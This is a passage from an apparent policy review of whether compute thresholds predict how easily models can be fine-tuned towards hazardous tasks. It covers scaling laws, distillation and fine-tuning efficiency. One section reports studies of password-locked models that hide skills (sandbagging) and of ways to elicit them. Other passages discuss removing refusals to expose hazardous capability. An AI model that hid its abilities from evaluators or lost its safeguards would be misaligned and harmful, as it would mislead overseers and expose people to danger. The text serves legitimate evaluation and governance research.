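Suppose L is 1 bit. A model that already has the skill might have losses of 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits on four examples, so it absorbs 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. A model that lacks the skill might average 4 bits over a thousand examples before it reaches the same final loss, so it absorbs 1,000 × (4 − 1) = 3,000 bits. If the answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new examples, and the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts.

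A single example can be enough for elicitation because it only has to indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. Teaching may require the model to meet many separate facts. In one of Donoway and colleagues' simplified cases, a task depends on k concepts, and the model must see each at least once in examples drawn at random. The expected number of examples is

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

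or about 519 for 100 concepts. They expect EDL per example to fall from the start during elicitation and to rise for a while during teaching. *Bits That Count*, which tested the measure on several model families and kinds of task, found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance.

EDL is a limited test because it depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. Whether a model "has" a skill is also partly a matter of degree, since a model that lacks a skill can already have learned most of what the skill requires. They report that teaching a model a component skill in advance, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

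### Password-locked models

Researchers can't easily test whether fine-tuning finds hidden skills unless they know which skills are hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding skills. They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but could not include a French–English dictionary.

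They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with about a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and checked how much of the hidden performance came back. The score with the password gave them a known level of skill to compare with the result, which evaluators normally lack. The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

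For the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model generated them, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, no matter how many examples it received.

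Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations was less reliable. It recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining faults but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were rarely correct answers to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove, so the team also trained tiny models of 18 million parameters that were locked from the beginning. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount. A more serious limitation is that the team had usually just strengthened the hidden skills by training, which may have made them easier to elicit than skills a model learned incidentally. The experiment suggests that eliciting an existing skill takes little data, but it doesn't measure how much data is needed to teach a new one, since every locked model already had the skill.

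Later studies mostly agree that eliciting a capability a model already has requires little change to its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 per cent of the gap. These figures count the parameters that training changed, and finding a small change can still take a lot of data. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, without changing any weights.

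*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows that the best method for recovering a hidden skill can depend on how the skill was hidden. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model, low-rank fine-tuning reached average accuracies of only 39 and 21 per cent, and results varied widely between trials. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58 and 51 per cent, so an evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would have greatly underestimated both models. When the skill was instead hidden by disrupting the model's internal processing, full fine-tuning of one version reached 58 per cent and the five examples only 27. An evaluator won't usually know which way a model's skill has been hidden.

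### Three invented pairs of models

The figures below are invented. All six models refuse hazardous requests at first and are scored out of 100 on the same hazardous task.

| Model | Tokens to remove refusals | Tokens to reach a score of 60 | Best score within 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 million | 80 |
| B | 100,000 | 200 million | 80 |
| C | 100,000 | 20 million | 65 |
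| D | 100,000 | 20 million | 90 |
| E | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80 |
| F | 100,000 | 400 million | 70 |

Models A and B have the same ceiling, but B takes 200 times as much training to reach 60. If each has 70 billion parameters, the computation costs about 60 cents for A and $117 for B at the prices used earlier for the European one-third rule. Both sums are too small to stop anybody, so the main obstacle with B is finding 200 million tokens of suitable text, which might be freely available or might take experts years to write. A 200-fold difference in training can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether data or compute is scarce.

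Models C and D need the same number of fine-tuning tokens to reach a score of 60, so an experiment that stopped there would rank them as equally dangerous. But if serious harm requires a score of 80, only D can reach it within the budget. C would need more than a billion tokens, if any known method can get it to 80.

E has the skill but refuses to use it, whereas F never learned it. An evaluator who only asks them hazardous questions will see both decline. After the same 100,000 tokens of refusal removal, E scores 60 or more, while F stops refusing but answers badly. To reach 60, F has to be taught the skill, which takes 4,000 times as many tokens. Developers who filter data, removing chosen subjects from the training set, hope to produce a model like F. E and F could have the same parameter count and almost the same training compute.

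### The argument in four premises

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early case for regulating models by their potential as well as their existing capabilities. It defined frontier models to include any general-purpose model that someone could fine-tune into a severe risk to public safety in a narrow field. Since nobody could reliably predict which models those would be, it suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute. It added that the definition should eventually account for more than compute, because better data and algorithms could also produce leading performance.

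For a threshold of this kind to protect against later fine-tuning, four premises have to hold:

1. Size or compute tracks general capability.
2. More capable checkpoints learn new tasks from less data.
3. This holds for hazardous tasks.
4. Differences in training data and method are too small to upset the ordering.

Premise 1 describes the starting checkpoint and does not directly concern any of the three quantities. It does matter for refusal removal, which is likely to expose more skill in a more capable model. The premise could also be true on average but wrong about particular models (see "Whether compute still measures capability"). For instance, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites work in which models of the same size either solved a task or failed it depending on their random starting values, and larger models were more likely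 to succeed.

Premise 2 is about how much fine-tuning a model needs (see "Whether larger models learn from fewer examples"). *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 worked examples greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, but helped the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions little or made them worse. This result may be about eliciting abilities the model already had, though, and premise 2 also has to cover teaching new ones. Even if premise 2 does hold for teaching, it doesn't show which models have higher ceilings, because a model that learns quickly at first may level off early. C would be an example if it needed less fine-tuning than D to reach 60. Advocates of a threshold who worry about the worst a model could become must also assume that more capable checkpoints finish higher.

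Premise 3 applies the claim about how much fine-tuning a model needs, and the further assumption about the ceiling, to dangerous subjects (see "Tests of hazardous capability across model sizes"). Tests of refusal removal alone can't establish this premise. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that removing safeguards made more difference in larger models, in both of the families it examined. This means that the larger models already had more skill that the safeguards were blocking, but it does not show that they would learn a missing hazardous skill with less fine-tuning.

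Premise 4 is relevant to all three quantities, because developers can train two models of the same size to differ in their refusals, their knowledge and their resistance to further training (see "Models of equal size that differ in what they can be taught"). Whether it holds depends on how much a model's size reduces the data it needs to learn a task, compared with how much its earlier training does. Suppose a model ten times larger needs half as much data, while earlier training in the right component skills cuts the data needed to a tenth. A small model with that training would then need as little data as a model about 2,000 times its size without it. If tenfold growth also cut the data to a tenth, the small model would match a model only ten times its size, and a threshold would misclassify far fewer models.

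## Whether compute still measures capability

The argument for a threshold depends on model size or training compute tracking general capability. Compute tracks capability well among models that one developer trains by the same method at about the same time. It does so less reliably across developers and years, and parameter count is a weaker guide than compute.

### Scaling laws

The case for using compute to measure capability rests on scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's prediction error, or loss. In the approximation Pistillo and Villalobos used, loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 29 per cent. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at other tasks.

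Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related compute to test results directly. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of ability. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(s(A − D))

where A is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, s a number that sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then related ability to training compute C by

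A = k ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the same scale. The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each generation.

Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate compute before training, and that the company renting out the processors can check the figure without seeing the data or the code. They add that a developer who evades a threshold by cutting compute usually ends up with a worse model.

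They nevertheless call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Suppose each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is perfect. If the relationships were linear and each quantity depended on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Known exceptions include tasks on which larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and others on which scores have jumped suddenly while loss fell smoothly.

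### Parameter counts and mixture-of-experts models

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public ranking of open models, the best average score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

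These cases are stronger evidence against parameters than against compute. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion. Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10²³. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much compute. Hooker's explanations could account for that remaining gap: better selection of training text, better training after pre-training, and improved architectures.

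Mixture-of-experts models make parameter counts even harder to interpret. The table uses the sizes and token counts that developers published for four open-weight models released between July 2024 and July 2025. It estimates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
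|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Kimi K2 comes first by total parameters and last by compute. Llama 3.1 405B comes third by total parameters but first by both other measures, because it is not a mixture of experts and uses every parameter for every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B is last by either count of parameters and second by compute. (The difference in compute between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 is too small for the formula to settle.)

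Newer releases show the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has about six times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but less than a quarter as many active parameters. It also took less compute to train, based on ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese training runs.

Hooker criticized the 2024 rules for not saying how to count the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and recommended including all of them. This is less of a problem for training compute than it seems, because the usual formula with active parameters already covers the operations of all the experts together. But a parameter threshold gives very different results depending on whether it counts total or active parameters.

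Ranking models by training compute can also mislead. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1 per cent despite using over eleven times as much training compute. The figures are DeepSeek's own, and V3 was released five months after Llama 3.1 405B.

### Algorithmic progress

Those five months matter because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, lists three earlier estimates of how long it takes for the required compute to halve: 16 months, about 9 months and, for language models, roughly 8 months. Halving every 8 months cuts the requirement by a factor of almost three each year.

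If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, a tenfold drop takes

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. At threefold a year that is 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate for an example in which a model that needed 10,000 H100 processors in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

Ho and colleagues obtained a faster rate. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To find the equivalent in compute, they divided by k and took the exponential:

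exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At sixfold a year, a tenfold drop takes 1.3 years. The estimate is very uncertain, however, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. The two older Llama generations gave central estimates of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

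Suppose a skill first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk. Three years later, the same skill would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the compute required fell threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10²² if it fell sixfold. At the rental prices used earlier for the one-third rule, the computation would cost about $510,000 or $64,000, down from about $14 million. At the sixfold rate, the compute would also be below the European guidelines' threshold for general-purpose models.

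This example assumes that the compute needed for a hazardous skill falls at the average rate, which none of these estimates tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked data, though progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests regularly convening an expert panel to do this, and points out that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Heim and Koessler argue that a lower threshold would keep up with capability but would also cover start-ups and academic groups that can barely afford to comply. They add that the threshold would have to fall no faster than algorithms improve, and possibly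 more slowly, because society may meanwhile get better at coping with models of a given capability.

Algorithmic progress affects comparisons less when the models date from the same time. If every developer's methods improve together, a model trained with ten times the compute of another should still be more capable. This doesn't hold for a compute threshold that stays fixed for years, or for a ranking of old and new open-weight models by how dangerous they might become, because both compare models from different dates.

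### Distillation

Developers' methods do not always improve at the same pace, because one developer can distil a much stronger model into a small one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers, along with six smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, DeepSeek reported these results:

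| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored about six times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics. By the usual formula for estimating training compute, Alibaba had used less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train the checkpoint that model started from. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME after distillation, but only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning and no teacher. R1's outputs evidently supplied something that the smaller model could not easily learn through reinforcement learning alone.

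The smallest distilled model, by contrast, did much worse than GPT-4o on the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Distillation had transferred a way of working through problems more readily than a body of facts. A mathematics score therefore cannot show how far a small model could catch up in biology, where both matter.

R1 had to be trained before it could teach other models, so the capability still appeared first in a model with more compute, as a defender of thresholds could point out. But R1 itself probably fell below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the further training would have had to triple the total to reach the threshold.

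Distillation causes problems for researchers too. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute of the final training run doesn't reflect all the computation behind such models. Regulators have the same problem with less information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check whether a company has used distillation to get around a threshold.

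### Inference compute and tools

Training compute does not include inference compute, the operations used to answer requests. A user can multiply inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or by collecting many answers. At two operations per active parameter per token, a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A thousand such answers take 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the compute used to train the model. On a hard problem with a checkable solution, a thousand attempts could find an answer that a single attempt would miss.

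Tools have a similar effect. Hooker gives the example of a model connected to a search system, which can use recent documents that were not in its training data. She considers this especially relevant to biological and cyber risks, where up-to-date knowledge matters. A model with a long context window can read whole books on a specialised subject before it answers. Several modest models can also work together as one system, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the combined system.

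Improvements made after pre-training yield an estimated 5- to 20-fold gain, which Hooker takes to mean that a compute threshold ignores much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler answer that such improvements raise the capability of all models and are unlikely to let a small model overtake one pre-trained with vastly more compute. Some of these improvements also work better on larger models.

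Whether compute still measures capability depends largely on which models receive the improvement. If one model has ten times the compute of another, a twentyfold gain in effective compute for only the model with less compute would put it ahead, but the same gain for both would leave their order unchanged.

Unequal gains can put a model trained with less compute ahead of one trained with more, as probably happened with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development and employs several of Ho's co-authors, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, and expected the drop to be temporary. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.56 units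 would ordinarily require about 28 times as much compute.

However, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. The comparison shows that compute can rank two released products in the wrong order, but it doesn't show what GPT-4.5 could have done with the same post-training. The larger model may have had more unused potential. For an open-weight model, that potential matters more than the ranking at release, because an outsider can add the missing training.

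In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defended thresholds because the frontier models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 weakens that claim. But the article had anticipated the general problem and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or also covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It conceded that the last option was a bit of a fudge.

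### What a crude measure is good for

Much of the dispute is about what should happen to a model once it crosses a compute threshold. Hooker objects to treating a FLOP count as a measure of risk, and notes that neither the American nor the European rules include a justification for the number chosen. She would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but think Hooker overlooks a threshold's use as a first filter. They would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then test those models' capabilities to decide which safeguards are necessary.

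Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) go further in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and argue that compute should not decide whether a release or any other risky step is acceptable. They would base that decision mainly on capability thresholds, which a developer could set with the help of estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. They think it would be better in principle to decide directly from those estimates, but that the estimates are still too unreliable to use alone.

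The standard of proof can be lower for reporting requirements than for bans. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes rules about what developers may do with their systems, which are like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they go about it, which are like a nutrition label. A ban on deploying certain models would require carefully weighing its benefits and drawbacks, and compute can be a poor basis for it. But if a rule only requires developers to register large models, a mistake means some company does unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns more about what developers are building.

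This answer is convincing for models that a threshold catches by mistake, but less convincing for models that it misses. Missing a model is less serious if the developer keeps the weights, because a regulator can still lower the threshold later. Nobody can recall published weights, so a threshold that works tolerably for closed models may let through open-weight models that nobody examines before release.

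Compute thresholds are particularly likely to miss specialised models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly supports governing AI through compute, lists dangerous specialised models that need little compute as a limit of the approach. Heim and Koessler say that AI tools for narrow biological tasks generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that their capabilities depend much more on data quality. A lower threshold for such models can be too strict. Hooker points to xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded the American threshold for biological data sixfold without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models.

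The Transformer article defends thresholds only as a way to notice when a dangerous capability first emerges. It expressly leaves aside what to do when algorithmic improvements bring the same capability to smaller models. Someone choosing an open-weight model to fine-tune can wait for those smaller models.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

A filter is also useful only if it lets most models through. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) forecast how many released models will exceed the two main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, by the end of 2028. In April 2025, they counted about 30 publicly available models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one.

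| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They first projected the world's total computation for AI. One source implied growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times, and they gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

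The forecast depends heavily on those assumptions, and the forecasters describe their weighting of the two growth rates as subjective. Their database contains only notable models, so the count is probably too low. But not every model above 10²⁵ FLOP will fall under the European rules, since some will never be offered in Europe and others may not count as general-purpose.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could realistically examine. But developers would soon be able to reach any fixed dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold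 a year, a capability that takes the threshold amount of compute today will take a twelfth of the threshold in one year and 1/144 of it in two.

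## Whether larger models learn from fewer examples

Within a model family, larger models usually need fewer fine-tuning examples than smaller ones to reach a given score on an ordinary task. This advantage varies greatly with the task and the method, and it shrinks among the largest models tested. Changing the pre-training data can also matter more than a tenfold difference in size.

Kaplan and colleagues first observed in pre-training that larger models reached a given loss after fewer tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Three later studies applied the idea to fine-tuning, and work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on them.

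### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pre-training on ordinary text helps a model learn Python, a programming language. They trained some models on Python alone, and pre-trained others on text before fine-tuning them on Python. Effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to match the pre-trained model's loss. They found that

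D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N the parameter count without embeddings. For models pre-trained on text, k was 1.9 × 10⁴, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The law holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce, which they defined as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within about 1 per cent of its best performance.

A model ten times larger therefore has about 2.4 (10^0.38) times as much effective data transferred (D_T). For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 1.4 × 10⁸ characters, or about 475 times the fine-tuning data. For a model with 400 million parameters, D_T would be about 1,140 times the fine-tuning data. The formula is only approximate, since a graph by Hernandez and colleagues shows a multiple of about 1,000 for the smaller model.

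D_T is not the fine-tuning cost of reaching a set score. It compares each model with an untrained one of its own size, so the yardstick changes with the model. Hernandez and colleagues do offer an exchange rate between size and data. Because β is about twice α, they reckon that ten times the parameters are worth about 100 times the fine-tuning data. (The unrounded exponents give 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130.)

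That rate holds D_T constant, so it shows how much fine-tuning data a larger model saves only if equal D_T means equal loss. This is roughly true where models trained from scratch have so little data that extra parameters don't help them, as happened in the experiments over wide ranges of model size. Elsewhere, converting D_T to loss requires a formula for the loss of models trained from scratch, and the team could not find one that fitted well.

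The experiments also covered only one target, Python, and only text prediction. When Python data was plentiful, small pre-trained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, an effect the team called ossification (see "Training that makes a model harder to change").

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different law to Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters:

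L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where L is the loss after fine-tuning, p the number of pre-training tokens, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the loss that no amount of data removes. G is the "transfer gap". As p grows, the term A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G stays, so general pre-training can reduce the need for fine-tuning data only so far. A subject with a large gap would leave a well-trained model needing many examples. The paper considers it quite possible that some other formula would predict the results better.

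### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning works on models with hundreds of millions of parameters even when there are only a few thousand examples, which is surprising if training has to find a good value for every parameter separately. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a task really requires. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

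θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, z a list of d numbers, and P a fixed random rule that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. Training could change only z, so the model could move in just d random directions. They repeated this with different values of d and looked for the smallest that reached 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave 85 per cent accuracy, for example, the target was 76.5.

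They found these values for two models from Google (BERT) and two from Facebook (RoBERTa). One task was to recognise paraphrased sentences, with about 3,700 training examples, and the other was to recognise equivalent questions, with about 363,000.

| Model | Paraphrases | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
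| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

A small number of directions can be enough because many settings of the weights solve a task about equally well, and together these settings form a kind of surface. In three-dimensional space, a random line will usually hit a plane but miss another line. In a space of D dimensions, a random slice of d dimensions can generally meet a flat set of solutions with s dimensions if d + s is at least D. A model with many spare parameters can have a set of solutions with almost D dimensions, so d can be small however large D is.

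This geometry doesn't explain why d falls as models grow. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that pre-training acts as a form of compression, so a model that already represents most of the distinctions a task depends on needs little extra information to perform it. When they retrained RoBERTa-Base, d fell steadily on six tasks as pre-training went on, although the pre-training data did not include the tasks. Across more than a dozen published models, d also tended to fall as parameter count rose.

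The comparison mixes eight model families with different pre-training because a controlled experiment, which would train one design at many sizes on the same data, was too expensive. In the table, RoBERTa-Base needs fewer directions than BERT-Large on both tasks despite having about a third as many parameters, so the difference in pre-training outweighed the difference in size.

The number of directions, d, also doesn't directly measure how many examples a model needs. Aghajanyan and colleagues relate d to the number of examples, m, with a bound under which the gap between training error and test error grows at most in proportion to √(d/m). If d falls to a quarter of its value, a quarter as many examples give the same bound. But the bound applies only to models trained in this restricted way, and it may be far from the actual gap. The 90 per cent target also differs between models, because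 it is set relative to each model's own full score.

More recent work treats measured intrinsic dimensions as rough estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that training may miss a solution that exists in a random slice, depending on settings such as the learning rate. In its small experiments, networks that kept only selected weights often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than random directions required. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA instead of random directions, which are hard to train with in larger models, so its figures can't be compared directly with those from 2020.

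The trend with size has nevertheless reappeared in reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by adjusting as few as one parameter. Training 13 parameters this way raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on a grade-school test from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 raised it only to 83. Larger models needed smaller changes to reach 95 per cent of their best performance. On an average of six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66 per cent of the improvement from full training, while training 16 gave the 3-billion-parameter model 29 per cent.

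Those thirteen numbers took many examples to train. Morris and colleagues went through all 7,500 problems in the training set three times and graded four attempts at each problem on every pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts.

### A joint law for model size and fine-tuning data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, came closer to measuring fine-tuning cost, because they predicted the loss after fine-tuning directly. They pre-trained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, and to summarise news articles. Their law is

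L = A / (X^α × D_f^β) + E

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is either the parameter count or the amount of pre-training data. Each choice of X has its own A and α.

Two models of different sizes reach the same loss when N^α × D_f^β is the same for both, so doubling the parameter count cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 2^(α/β). For full fine-tuning on German, where α is 0.52 and β is 0.15, this factor is about 11. The last column below applies the same calculation to the other fitted exponents.

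| Task and method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pre-training data | Exponent for fine-tuning data | Cut in examples from doubling model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11-fold |
| Chinese, full | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5-fold |
| Summaries, full | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 7-fold |
| German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 22-fold |
| Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 5,400-fold |
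| Summaries, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.03 | 13-fold |

These results support premise 2, but the 5,400-fold figure is a reason not to take the size of the effect literally. Extra examples hardly helped LoRA on the Chinese task, so by this measure an improvement from any other source is equivalent to adding a vast amount of data. The fit also uses only four model sizes, and it predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's results poorly, particularly on this task. Zhang and colleagues partly blame unstable pre-training of that model.

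Model size mattered more than pre-training data in every row. For full fine-tuning on German, doubling the parameters cuts the examples needed 11-fold, while doubling the pre-training data cuts them only 2.6-fold. Either change doubles training compute, so two models with the same training compute could need different numbers of examples, which complicates setting a compute threshold. However, the estimate for pre-training data comes from unfinished versions of a single 1-billion-parameter model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is not ideal.

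The ranking of size above pre-training data may not hold for all types of model either. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that for models that process images, pre-training data had the greatest influence, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data. *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, argues that the best use of compute is hard to calculate for models that handle both images and text, because model size, pre-training tokens and fine-tuning tokens all affect the result.

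Other researchers have questioned the shape of the curve. Lin et al. (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-Tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found a phase before the power law sets in, which they explain with a "pre-learned data size", a term that accounts for what the model has already learned. They warn that other ways of choosing a model to fine-tune can produce rankings negatively correlated with the correct one. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) combines a power law with effective data transferred, but must fit five numbers separately for each subject.

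Researchers also disagree about how to count the data. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates the number of examples from their average length, since a few long documents and many short ones can contain the same number of tokens. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which concerns models that search for documents, criticises earlier laws in that field for assuming that a model sees each example only once, whereas fine-tuning usually repeats them.

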